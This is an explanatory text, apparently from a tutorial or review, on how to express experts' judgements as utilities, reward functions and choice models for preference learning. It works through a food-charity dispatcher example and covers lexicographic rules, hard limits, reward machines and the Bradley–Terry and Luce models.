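A *lexicographic rule* ranks options by the most important criterion and uses each later criterion only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. An emergency department follows such a rule if it always treats the most urgent patient first and considers waiting time only between equally urgent patients. The ranking is complete and transitive, but Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function, which gives each option a single number, can represent it if the criteria vary continuously.

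To see why, suppose the dispatcher always serves whoever has waited longest, measured with perfect precision, and prefers the shorter drive only when two recipients have waited equally long. For each waiting time, a 10-minute drive must then have a higher utility than a 60-minute drive, and these two utilities mark the ends of an interval. The interval for a longer wait lies entirely above the interval for a shorter one, because a longer wait outweighs any difference in driving time. So the intervals never overlap, and each contains a fraction that none of the others contains. But there are more possible waiting times than fractions, because it is possible to number all the fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not all the points on a line. So no utility can represent the dispatcher's rule.

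*The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) discusses the exact condition for a utility to exist. There must be a list of options, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, such that whenever the expert strictly prefers x to y, some option on the list is no better than x and no worse than y. The dispatcher's rule does not meet this condition because every waiting time would need its own entry.

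Real records are less precise. If the charity counts waiting time in whole weeks and no drive takes longer than 60 minutes, this score follows the dispatcher's rule exactly:

score = 61 × weeks − minutes

One extra week adds 61 points, and the drive can subtract at most 60. In general, the weight has to exceed the largest possible difference in the lower-priority criterion divided by the smallest possible difference in the higher-priority one. If the charity counted days, each day would need a weight of 61, or 427 per week. If it counted hours, a week would need 10,248. The weight grows without limit as the measurements become finer, so no finite weight works when waiting time is continuous.

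Criteria with yes-or-no answers are easier to handle. A dispatcher might first ask whether a recipient has gone a month without food, then whether it has a fridge, and finally whether it is within half an hour's drive. Awarding 4, 2 and 1 points for a yes reproduces this order of priority, because each yes is worth more than all the later ones combined. Such questions are efficient, as Mandler notes, and ten of them can sort options into 1,024 ranks.

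When a single utility doesn't exist, an ordered list of utilities can take its place. Mandler shows that a lexicographic rule with n continuous criteria needs only n utilities, one per criterion. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* extends the idea to gambles by giving each gamble a list of average utilities and comparing the lists in order. This requires dropping the continuity axiom, because no gamble on a lower criterion can make up for a loss on a higher one.

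### Hard limits

With a *hard limit*, the expert rejects every option on the wrong side of a threshold and ranks the rest by other criteria. For example, a radiotherapist may rule out any plan that gives the spinal cord more than a certain dose, however well the plan treats the tumour.

Suppose that the dispatcher must never leave anyone waiting for more than eight weeks. Within that limit, shorter drives are better, and drives last at most 60 minutes. A programmer might write this as

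cost = minutes + 100 if anyone waits more than eight weeks

The formula assigns a cost of at most 60 to any plan that keeps everyone within the limit and at least 100 to any plan that breaches it, so it correctly ranks all outcomes that are certain.

Now suppose the dispatcher can choose between a 30-minute drive that carries no risk of a breach and a 28-minute drive by a less reliable volunteer, which adds a 1% risk. The second plan's average cost is 28 + 0.01 × 100 = 29, so a system that minimises average cost will choose it. In fact, the system will accept a 1% added risk of breaking a rule that it should never break whenever this saves more than one minute. A larger penalty makes such bargains rarer:

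| Penalty for a breach | Saving that justifies a 1% added risk | Added risk that an hour's saving justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | More than 1 minute | Up to 60% |
| 1,000 minutes | More than 10 minutes | Up to 6% |
| 10,000 minutes | More than 100 minutes, which is impossible | Up to 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 minutes | More than 10,000 minutes, which is impossible | Up to 0.006% |

If time is measured in minutes and the penalty is P, saving an hour justifies any added risk below 60/P. A large enough penalty can represent the judgement that saving an hour never justifies added risk, provided that plans which differ in risk always differ by at least some known amount. Without that minimum difference, no finite penalty can represent this judgement.

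But the dispatcher may not mean "never" either. Any volunteer might cancel, so every plan carries some risk. A dispatcher who took the rule literally would send a volunteer on an hour's drive to cut the risk from two in a million to one in a million. A dispatcher who finds this absurd has a finite penalty, though probably one far above 100 minutes. The mistake was to choose the formula's penalty by looking only at outcomes that were certain.

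The dispatcher might instead mean that the risk of a breach must not exceed 1%. No penalty can represent this limit on a probability. Suppose that plan A takes 50 minutes without risk, while plan B takes 20 minutes with a 2% risk. Plan B exceeds the limit, so the dispatcher chooses A. The dispatcher then learns that, under either plan, there is a 50% chance that a backup driver will take over, with a risk-free drive of 30 minutes. Plan B now has a risk of only 1% and an average drive of 25 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for A, so the dispatcher switches to B. A penalty of P minutes produces the first choice only if 50 is less than 20 + 0.02P, so P must be above 1,500. It produces the second only if 25 + 0.01P is less than 40, so P must be below 1,500. The switch violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that limits on average results can break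 both independence and continuity.

One solution is to keep the limit out of the utility. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks investors about their preferences and then recommends a portfolio. The system keeps a weight for each criterion and a separate set of rules. A hard rule disqualifies any portfolio that violates it. A soft rule lowers the portfolio's score, depending on how severe the violation is and how confident the user is in the rule. This works well for limits on known features, such as a portfolio's fees. For limits on uncertain events, somebody still has to decide how much risk counts as a violation.

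### Preferences that depend on something else

A doctor may prefer ibuprofen to paracetamol for back pain, but prefer paracetamol if the patient takes blood thinners. This is a *conditional preference*, in which the preferred value of one feature depends on the value of another.

Suppose the dispatcher also chooses the time of delivery. The pantry opens early, so its bread should arrive in the morning. The shelter cooks dinner, so its bread should arrive in the afternoon. An additive utility can't represent this rule, because the morning would need a higher score than the afternoon for the pantry and a lower one for the shelter. A utility with a separate score for each of the four combinations of recipient and time can represent it. However, ten features with two values each have 1,024 combinations, too many to score by hand.

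Computer scientists often write such preferences as a *CP-net*, or conditional preference network. Each feature has a table with the preferred order of its values, and arrows show which other features that order depends on. Here an arrow runs from the recipient to the delivery time. Each table entry holds only when all other features are equal. If the arrows form no loops, at least one complete ranking agrees with all the tables, so a utility exists.

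CP-nets can imply more than the expert intended. Suppose the dispatcher adds that, at any given time of day, the pantry is a better choice than the shelter. This fixes the whole ranking:

pantry in the morning ≻ pantry in the afternoon ≻ shelter in the afternoon ≻ shelter in the morning

(The symbol ≻ means "is strictly better than".) The pantry at its worse time now ranks above the shelter at its better time, because both are afternoon deliveries. A dispatcher who stated the rule without thinking of that case might well disagree with this ranking. In other cases the tables leave pairs of options unranked, and many utilities fit the tables. A further comparison can rank such a pair.

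### The order of events

Some rules specify the order of actions. A nurse gives an anti-nausea drug before chemotherapy, and the dispatcher phones a recipient before sending a volunteer, in case nobody is there. A single number can easily represent such a rule if it applies to a complete trajectory. For example, a call followed by a drive might score 1, doing nothing 0, and a drive without a call −1.

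Reinforcement learning normally builds this total from a reward for each step. This is usually a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current situation and action, not on earlier ones. Suppose waiting earns 0 and the situation doesn't record whether the dispatcher has called. Driving without a call is worse than doing nothing, so driving must earn less than 0. A call that leads to no delivery is no better than doing nothing, so calling can earn at most 0. A call followed by a drive therefore earns less than doing nothing, even though it is the only sequence the dispatcher wants.

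The remedy is to record whether the call was made. A *reward machine*, a small diagram of states, keeps track of such events. *RM-VLM* (2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a list of events to watch for, a rule that moves the machine between states when events occur, and a reward for each move. The dispatcher's machine starts in "not called" and moves to "called" after the phone call. A drive earns 1 in "called" and −1 in "not called". The reward now depends only on the current situation and the machine's state, so standard algorithms can use it.

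*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a mining robot that earns 1 for bringing gold to a marketplace and 1.1 for bringing platinum. It earns nothing if it breaks the prescribed order or steps on a trap. A successful seven-step run earns 0 six times and then 1, and the last reward can't be assigned correctly without a memory of what the robot collected.

Reward machines have two main limitations. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) points out that somebody has to supply a separate function to detect when an event has happened. Reward machines also have a fixed number of states, which *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) describes as a problem for tasks that involve counting. A machine can count weeks up to a limit of eight, but it can't check that a volunteer returned as many crates as they borrowed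 if the number of crates has no upper limit.

### What rewards for single steps leave out

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. In one version of the question, a person lists the acceptable policies, and the reward function has to give all of them the highest total and every other policy a lower one. They proved that no Markov reward can do this for some tasks in some environments, such as when a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

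A version with the dispatcher shows why. Bread arrives every Monday and Thursday and can go to the shelter (S) or the pantry (P). The two deliveries should go to different recipients, and it doesn't matter which comes first. The system knows only what day it is. If m is the reward for Monday's choice and t is the reward for Thursday's, then

[m(S) + t(P)] + [m(P) + t(S)] = [m(S) + t(S)] + [m(P) + t(P)]

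The left side adds the totals of the two acceptable plans, and the right side adds the totals of the two unacceptable ones. Since the sums are equal, the acceptable plans can't both have higher totals than the unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards are.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or proves that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed greatly. Real experts don't choose acceptable policies at random, though, so these experiments are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

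Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard, requiring the reward to rank all policies as the expert does. If only the best policy matters, the question is nearly trivial, because for any fixed policy that picks one action in each situation, a designer can give a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the others. But the designer must already know the best policy to do this. In practice, a learner rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to guide it towards the better of two imperfect ones.

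Under this standard, Skalse and Abate prove that one Markov reward can combine several others only as a weighted sum with fixed weights. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes ranking policies lexicographically, setting a hard limit on one of the rewards, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and judging a policy by its worst result on any criterion. Suppose the dispatcher wants to maximize the amount received by whichever recipient gets less food. The right recipient today may depend on who received food yesterday, but a Markov reward always has a best policy that doesn't depend on the past.

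A utility for complete outcomes can represent caution, but caution is also difficult to represent when the learner adds up rewards for individual steps. Suppose two deliveries are worth 5 and 6 points and the dispatcher's utility is the square root of the total. The first delivery adds √5, or about 2.24. The second adds √11 − √5, or about 1.08, but would have added √6, or about 2.45, if it had come first. Its reward therefore depends on what came before. Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their totals can differ only in their zero point and unit.

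They also describe tasks that concern what the system could do, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The dispatcher might want to avoid any schedule that makes it impossible to serve everyone within eight weeks. Which schedules those are depends on how many volunteers there are. A Markov reward can express the rule for one known set of volunteers, but someone has to identify the schedules to avoid, and do so again whenever a volunteer leaves.

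### More memory or more rewards

These results bear on the *reward hypothesis*, a conjecture by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that maximising a sum of rewards can capture every goal. Bowling and colleagues worked out what the hypothesis requires. They start from preferences over gambles between *histories*, which are records of everything the system has observed and done. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, a utility u exists for histories, and a designer can define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises u:

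reward for the step = u(history including the step) − u(history before it)

When the rewards are added, every term cancels except the utilities of the complete history and the empty history. So a reward for each step always exists, as long as it is allowed to depend on the entire past.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Suppose that the same step s comes before two possible futures, A and B. The axiom requires that

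u(s then A) − u(s then B) = γ(s) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(s) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on s. The first step may shrink the difference between the two futures, but it can't reverse it. The Monday and Thursday deliveries break this axiom, because Monday's choice reverses the preference on Thursday. If γ is always 1, the reward is a plain sum. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion, that preferences which satisfy the four axioms may need a multiplier as well as a reward at each step. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, anyone who writes a Markov reward commits the goal to all five axioms, whether or not they suit it.

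If a preference violates only the fifth axiom, more memory solves the problem. Thursday's situation can include Monday's recipient, and a cautious dispatcher's system can keep a running total. The dispatcher's original formula already uses this kind of memory, because "weeks since last delivery" summarises the past in one number. But remembering everything is impractical. Abel and colleagues point out that the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that a learner would struggle to learn from them. The memory therefore has to be short, so somebody must know what to include in it.

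Adding memory doesn't let a single reward represent preferences that violate independence or continuity, such as a 1% limit on risk or a strict priority that applies to gambles. These require several rewards and a rule for combining them. Bowling and colleagues cite Miura's 2022 proof that several Markov rewards can express strictly more than a single one can. Skalse and Abate note that learning algorithms already exist for strict priorities and for limits. Many of these algorithms handle only one type of rule.

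Abel and Ho (2026) observe in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that much of the appeal of Markov rewards comes from making planning easier, rather than from what they can express. A program can work out the value of each situation from the values of the situations that follow it. Most methods that learn rewards from people's choices also assume a single Markov reward. If the expert follows a rule that no such reward can represent, the method will still return one, and that reward will be wrong in some cases however many questions the expert answers.

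The table lists the forms of judgement and what each one requires.

| Form of judgement | Example | Can one number hold it? | What is needed if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking | An editor orders manuscripts | Yes, if the ranking is complete and transitive and the options can be numbered | Several utilities, if some options are incomparable |
| Steady trade-offs | A planner weighs an airport's cost, noise and safety | Yes, as a sum, if the criteria are independent | Scores for combinations of criteria |
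| Attitude to risk | A surgeon accepts a 5% risk of death for a likely cure | Yes for complete outcomes, if the four axioms hold | A running total, if the rewards are for single steps |
| Strict priority | Urgency comes before waiting time | Only if the criteria change in fixed steps and the outcomes are certain | An ordered list of utilities |
| Hard limit | Nobody waits more than eight weeks | Yes for certain outcomes, with a large penalty; under risk, only if the expert would accept some small risk | A separate limit on the outcome or its probability |
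| Conditional preference | Mornings for the pantry, afternoons for the shelter | Yes, but not as a sum over separate features | A score for each combination, or a CP-net |
| Order of events | Phone before sending a volunteer | Yes for a complete trajectory, but not as a sum of Markov rewards | A reward machine or another form of memory |
| Keeping options open | Always be able to serve everyone in time | Only for one known environment | A reward that depends on what is possible |

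## What does one answer tell the learner?

Suppose the dispatcher's judgement follows the formula score = v × weeks − minutes, and the learner only has to find v. Recipient A is 10 minutes away and has waited 2 weeks, while recipient B is 30 minutes away and has waited 6 weeks. If the dispatcher picks B and never makes mistakes, then 6v − 30 is greater than 2v − 10, so v is greater than 5. The learner can't tell how much greater, because the dispatcher would pick B whether v were 6 or 60.

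The threshold of each such pair is the number of extra minutes divided by the number of extra weeks. To find out whether v is closer to 6 or to 8, the learner needs a pair with a threshold of about 7. But if v is 7, the two recipients in that pair have about the same score, and the dispatcher will find it hard to choose. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that a learner has to observe close decisions like this one to identify a person's preferences exactly, even though these decisions are probably the hardest for the person to make.

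People make mistakes on difficult questions, so the learner needs a *response model*, a formula that gives the probability of each answer from the utilities of the options.

### Two options

In Thurstone's model, the expert perceives each utility with some random error and picks whichever option seems better at that moment. If the errors follow a bell curve, then

P(B over A) = Φ((u(B) − u(A)) / c)

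where c is the typical error in the perceived difference and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The *Bradley–Terry model* uses a curve of nearly the same shape that is easier to calculate:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(B) − u(A))))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power of x. The larger β is, the more reliably the expert picks the better option. If β is 0, the expert picks at random.

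If v is 7 and β is 0.25, A scores 4 and B scores 12, so β times the difference is 2, and the dispatcher picks B with probability 0.88. If asked this question twice, the dispatcher would give the same answer 79% of the time. That is about as consistent as the Novartis chemists, whose kappa of 0.6 on repeated pairs corresponds to 80% agreement if half of the answers would agree by chance.

A single answer now shifts the learner's beliefs without settling them. If the learner first thought v was equally likely to be 3, 6 or 9, the choice of B raises the probability of 9 from 33% to 54% and lowers that of 3 to 7%.

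Thurstone's formula with the same spread of errors gives 0.86 instead of 0.88, so the choice of formula hardly matters for close pairs. The formulas differ more when one option is clearly better. If B led by 30 points, the Bradley–Terry model would predict a mistake about once in 1,800 questions, and Thurstone's model about once in 56,000. A careless click will therefore change the learner's estimates more under Thurstone's model.

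The probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the utilities, so an expert with a β of 0.5 and utilities half as large would give the same answers. The dispatcher's formula avoids this ambiguity because a minute of driving always counts as one point. If all the weights are unknown, a common solution is to set β to 1 and let the size of the weights reflect the expert's consistency.

Using a single β also means assuming that the expert pays equal attention to every feature. A dispatcher in a hurry might look at the driving times and barely notice the weeks. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) replaces β with a separate consistency for each feature in each question, based on an assumption about which features the expert will notice.

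### Three or more options

The psychologist Duncan Luce extended the formula to longer lists in 1959. The probability that the expert names option i as the best is

P(i is best) = exp(β × u(i)) / [exp(β × u(1)) + … + exp(β × u(K))]

where K is the number of options. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the dispatcher can also choose recipient C, which is 10 minutes away, has waited 1 week and scores −3. The three exponentials are 2.72 for A, 20.09 for B and 0.47 for C, so the dispatcher names B with probability 0.86, A with 0.12 and C with 0.02.

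For a full ranking, the *Plackett–Luce model* assumes that the expert names the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of a ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. The dispatcher ranks B first with probability 0.86 and then prefers A to C with probability 0.85, so the ranking B, A, C has probability 0.74.

In a *best–worst choice*, the expert names only the best and the worst option. A simple model uses Luce's formula for the choice of the best, then reverses the signs of the utilities and uses the formula again for the choice of the worst from the remaining options. With four options, the two answers settle five of the six pairwise comparisons, all except the one between the middle two.

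An expert can also answer that two options are about equal. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, model this with a minimum perceivable difference, δ:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − β × (u(B) − u(A))))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A over B) × P(B over A)

If δ is 0, the expert never answers "about equal" and the first line is the Bradley–Terry model. If δ is 1, the dispatcher picks B with probability 0.73, says "about equal" with probability 0.22 and wrongly picks A with probability 0.05. "About equal" is a useful answer because it suggests that v is close to 5, while a choice of B only suggests that v is higher than 5. It doesn't mean that the dispatcher can't compare A and B, which would need a separate answer.

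In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, letting users answer "about equal" reduced the number of wrong answers. This follows almost directly from the formula, since the simulated users answered according to it. The people in their user studies had to pick one of the two options, so those studies didn't test whether real experts use "about equal" as the formula predicts.

### Bits and seconds

Information is usually measured in *bits*. One bit is what the learner gains from a reliable answer to a question with two equally likely answers. When an expert who never errs picks the best of K options, the learner finds out that the winner beats each of the other K − 1, but not how those others rank against each other. The answer provides at most log₂ K bits, because there are only K possible answers, and it provides that many only if all K seemed equally likely beforehand. Picking the best of ten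 options therefore settles nine comparisons but provides at most about 3.3 bits.

Experts do err, which lowers these figures. Bıyık and colleagues calculate the expected information as

information = learner's uncertainty about the answer − expert's own uncertainty

One example is a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate and knows only that the right speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would rule out half of the possible speeds if the user could answer correctly. But hardly anyone can see the difference, so the answer is close to a coin flip and tells the robot almost nothing. The formula for how much an answer tells the learner can also help it choose its next question.

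For the learner who thinks that v is 3, 6 or 9, comparing A and B gives 0.47 bits on average. Most of the shortfall from one bit is due to the dispatcher's inconsistency. Adding C and asking for the best of the three raises the average only to 0.50 bits, while a full ranking of the three gives 0.64. Bıyık notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) that a demonstration contains more information, because it shows the learner an action at every step.

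Whether a longer question is worthwhile also depends on how long it takes to answer. In *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) timed 408 crowd workers who ranked New York hotels by dragging them into order. The workers saw each hotel's guest rating, price, and travel times to Times Square and the nearest airport. Ranking a complete list took about 5.33 seconds per hotel, while ranking only the best k of ten took about 32.25 + 1.38k seconds in total. The table combines these times with the most information a perfectly consistent person could reveal.

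| Question | Comparisons settled | Maximum information | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 bit | 11 seconds |
| Best of 10 | 9 of 45 | 3.3 bits | 34 seconds |
| Best and worst of 10 | 17 of 45 | 6.5 bits | Not measured |
| Full ranking of 10 | 45 of 45 | 21.8 bits | 46 to 53 seconds |

Ranking all ten hotels took the workers only 12 to 20 seconds longer than naming the best one, apparently because they spent most of their time reading about the hotels and forming an opinion. Zhao and colleagues then simulated a learner that had a fixed budget and could ask for a comparison of two options, the best of ten or a full ranking of ten. When it chose questions that gave the most information per dollar, it rarely asked for the best of ten, and one version asked for full rankings almost every time.

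This advantage depends on how much the learner has to find out. The simulation had nine unknown weights, so people could rank the options in many ways. If v is the only unknown, each pair of recipients swaps order at most once as v rises, so ten recipients have at most 46 possible rankings. That limits a full ranking to 5.5 bits, or about 0.11 bits per second, compared with 0.09 for a pair and 0.10 for the best of ten. For the dispatcher, the three formats would be about equally efficient at best. The crowd workers also earned the equivalent of $3.16 an hour and had reason to hurry, so an expert with more at stake may take longer to answer.

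*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) found a larger difference between pairs and rankings. Chen and colleagues asked 21 crowd workers to choose a magazine cover that struck a given balance between realism and vivid colours. A pairwise comparison took 2.8 seconds on average, a full ranking 11.5 and a partial ranking 16.7. In a fourth format, which took 9.7 seconds, people used sliders to set a target and a strict limit for each quality, one change at a time. Chen and colleagues treat these times as a ratio of about 1 for a pair, 3 for the sliders, 4 for a full ranking and 5 for a partial one, although a partial ranking took nearly six times as long as a pair. The times for both kinds of ranking varied widely, with standard deviations of 12 to 14 seconds.

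Ranking some of the images took longer than ranking all of them, the opposite of what the hotel study found. Chen and colleagues suggest that people first had to decide which images to rank. In the hotel study, a green bar marked how many places counted, and people just sorted the list above it. The design of the screen can therefore matter as much as the format.

Participants also found a full ranking less mentally demanding than a pair, rating the effort at 2.25 against 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 5, even though the ranking took four times as long. Setting bounds took the most effort (3.75), but participants felt that it expressed their preferences best. In a further test, an expert had half an hour per patient to plan radiotherapy for three past cases of cervical cancer. When the expert set bounds, the plans scored 11% above those that doctors had approved, and with pairs or rankings they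 scored about 20% below. One expert and three patients are too few to generalise from, and bounds require the expert to write down numbers, which comparisons are meant to avoid.

These times don't apply if an AI model answers the questions. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026), a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, judged pictures of a simulated robot arm. It either picked the better of two pictures or ranked three, four or five. The robot then used a reward function based on these answers to learn to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. The model answered four questions per round in every format, so a robot trained on rankings of five received ten times as many comparisons as one trained on pairs.

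The extra comparisons made little difference. With single pairs, the robot opened the drawer in 89% of attempts, closed the door in 39% and pressed the button in 38%. With the Plackett–Luce model and the best ranking length for each task, its success rates were 86%, 54% and 41%. Each figure is an average over only five training runs, and the standard errors were as high as 20 percentage points. Katkuri and colleagues also split the rankings into pairs and used the Bradley–Terry model instead, which made no significant difference once they corrected for the number of tests. They conclude that no single ranking length or model is best for every task. No human answered the questions, so the study didn't test how well people would rank five similar pictures.

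### Why near-duplicates are a problem

Luce's formula has a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The odds of choosing B over A are 7.4 to 1 whether or not C is on the list. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) notes that Luce proved that any model with this property is equivalent to his formula.

In 1960, Debreu pointed out that this can't be right if two options are nearly the same. Transport researchers call this the red bus/blue bus problem. In the version in *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013), a traveller drives half of the time and otherwise takes either a red bus or a blue bus, which are identical apart from their colour and leave at the same moment. Luce's formula fits this with probabilities of 50% for the car and 25% for each bus. If the blue bus stops running, the formula predicts that the traveller will drive two thirds of the time, because it keeps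 the odds of car to red bus at 2 to 1. A real traveller would take the red bus instead of the blue one and still drive half of the time.

The dispatcher's list could easily contain near-duplicates, such as several pantries on the same street. Suppose there are ten recipients like A and one like B. The formula predicts that the dispatcher will choose one of the ten pantries 58% of the time, although B has the highest score. If the dispatcher instead treats the pantries as one option and still picks B 88% of the time, a learner that relies on the formula will greatly overestimate B's lead, estimating v at 9.3 instead of 7 even with the correct β.

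*RLHF and IIA* (2023) describes the same problem in the training of language models. If people are equally likely to prefer "dog" and "cat" as a guess at someone's favourite pet, adding "feline" to the list reduces the predicted share for "dog" from a half to a third. The problem also arises when people choose between robot trajectories, because a robot can carry out almost the same movement in countless ways. *LESS is More* (2020) aims to replace Luce's formula with a model of human choice designed for trajectories.

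Options that aren't duplicates can change people's choices too. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) cites evidence that people's odds of choosing one option over another shift when the list includes a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the others. Recipient C is a decoy because it is as far away as A and has waited less time. Including C may make A look better than it would next to B alone.

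One remedy is to split the choice into stages, first between car and bus and then between the buses, but someone has to define the groups in advance. The model in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) instead measures how similar the options are and discounts redundant ones, so exact copies no longer affect the result. The learner can also leave near-duplicates off the list or ask only about pairs.

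But pairwise comparisons can fail to show that two options are alike. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a version of Thurstone's model in which the utilities of different options can rise and fall together. If all options are equally good on average, every pair splits 50–50 whether or not their utilities are correlated, so no number of pairwise answers can reveal the correlation. The paper proves that asking for the best of three options can reveal it.

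In their simulations, the options were correlated but equally good on average. The learner saw how a person ranked four options and had to predict that person's choice between two others. A model trained on pairs did no better than chance, while one trained on best-of-three choices was right 67% or 79% of the time, depending on the pattern of correlations. The gain was much smaller on real data about sushi, jokes and films, where Luce's formula was usually within two percentage points of the best-of-three model. These correlations mostly reflect differences between people, such as whether someone who likes one Spider-Man film also likes the next. With a single dispatcher, they would come from errors that affect similar recipients in the same way.

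### When the Bradley–Terry model fits

The Bradley–Terry model can mispredict choices between near-duplicates, even when the learner asks only about pairs. Suppose recipient D has waited exactly as long as B and is one minute closer. The model predicts that the dispatcher will pick D over B only 56% of the time, because their scores differ by a single point. In practice, a dispatcher who sees that the only difference is a shorter drive will pick D almost every time, say 99 times out of 100.

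In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply, so if the odds are 99 to 1 for D over B and 7.4 to 1 for B over A, they have to be about 730 to 1 for D over A. But comparing D with A is almost the same question as comparing B with A, so the true odds are probably nearer 9 to 1, and no choice of utilities can match all three of these odds.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a general condition for the model to fit. They treat each answer as a record of a winner and a loser in some context, such as a question to a chatbot. The model fits if, within each context, the winner and the loser are independent, so that knowing which option won is no help in guessing which one it beat. Let w(i) be how often option i appears as a winner and l(i) how often it appears as a loser. Independence means that i beats j in a share w(i)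 × l(j) of the records, so the odds of i over j are

[w(i) × l(j)] / [w(j) × l(i)] = [w(i) / l(i)] / [w(j) / l(j)]

Each option contributes one number to these odds, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. With β set to 1, the utility of option i is the logarithm of w(i) / l(i). Conversely, if the model fits, some set of independent records would produce the same preferences, though the actual records need not be independent.

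Developers can make the condition hold by drawing the better and worse answers separately from two sources. They break it if they produce the better answer by editing the worse one, because the better answer then depends on the worse one. Pukdee and colleagues describe such editing as a warning sign that the model may be wrong for the data. B and D are a pair of this kind.

If the model doesn't fit, training still produces the utilities whose predictions come closest to the expert's actual choices, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. More data can't remove the remaining error. When Pukdee and colleagues generated answers that followed the model, increasing the number of answers from 128 to about 131,000 cut the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When the answers didn't follow the model, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points.

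The choice of pairs can therefore distort what the learner concludes. If the learner had asked only about pairs like B and D, it would estimate the dispatcher's consistency at 4.6 instead of 0.25. It would then treat an answer about A and B as almost certainly correct, although the dispatcher gets that question wrong 12% of the time. A single wrong answer would lead it to conclude that v is below 5.

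## How do the answers become a cost function?

Before the learner can use any answers, someone has to list the features that may matter and assume a formula that combines them. For the dispatcher, the features are minutes and weeks, and the formula is the earlier score with its sign reversed:

cost = minutes − v × weeks

The learner then asks a question, uses the answer to narrow down v, and either asks another question or stops. Once it stops, a planner minimises the resulting cost.

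Most robots that learn from comparisons use a similar formula with more features, such as the length of a trajectory or the time it spends near an obstacle. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. If the expert prefers trajectory A, with features a₁ to aₙ, to trajectory B, with features b₁ to bₙ, then

w₁ × (a₁ − b₁) + … + wₙ × (aₙ − bₙ) > 0

The learner can measure all the features, so only the weights are unknown. Each answer rules out the weights that don't satisfy the inequality.

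### Halving the range

Suppose the learner knows only that v is between 0 and 20, and that the dispatcher never makes mistakes. Three questions narrow the range considerably:

| First recipient | Second recipient | Value of v tested | Dispatcher's choice | Range of v afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, 1 week | 40 minutes, 4 weeks | 10 | First | 0 to 10 |
| 10 minutes, 2 weeks | 30 minutes, 6 weeks | 5 | Second | 5 to 10 |
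| 10 minutes, 2 weeks | 25 minutes, 4 weeks | 7.5 | First | 5 to 7.5 |

When the learner chooses its questions, each answer halves the range, so eight answers narrow it to less than 0.1. A learner that only watches the dispatcher's ordinary decisions cannot choose which pairs it sees. If the test values are spread evenly between 0 and 20, it needs about 400 decisions to narrow the range to 0.1. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* proves that such a learner needs about twice as many decisions to halve its error.

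More weights require more questions. Halving the range of each of eight weights shrinks the set of possible weights by a factor of 2⁸, which takes at least eight perfect answers. The number of questions also depends on the starting range, which can come from common sense or from a few demonstrations, as *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) proposes.

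### What a wrong answer does

If v is really 7 and the dispatcher answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts with a β of 0.25, the three answers in the table are correct with probabilities of 90%, 88% and 56%. All three are correct only 45% of the time. Otherwise, the halving method rules out the true value of v.

The learner can't recover if the first answer is wrong. It limits its search to values of v between 10 and 20 and never tests a lower value again. Every later correct answer moves the estimate closer to 10, and the learner's confidence in this wrong result grows.

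A probabilistic learner never rules out any value completely. After each answer it updates its belief in every possible v:

new belief in v ∝ old belief in v × probability of the answer if v is true

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the learner rescales the beliefs so they add up to 1. If the learner starts with equal belief in all values from 0 to 20, a wrong first answer leaves a 9% probability that v is below 10. Correct answers to the second and third questions bring the average estimate to 10.5. If the learner then repeats the first question and gets the correct answer, the estimate falls to 8.8. The halving method would have no possible values left after the same answers, because v can't be both above 10 and below 7.5.

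Because of this protection, the probabilistic learner needs more answers than the halving method to become equally certain. When the first three answers are all correct, it estimates v at 6.5, which is close to 7, but assigns only a 46% probability to the range from 5 to 7.5.

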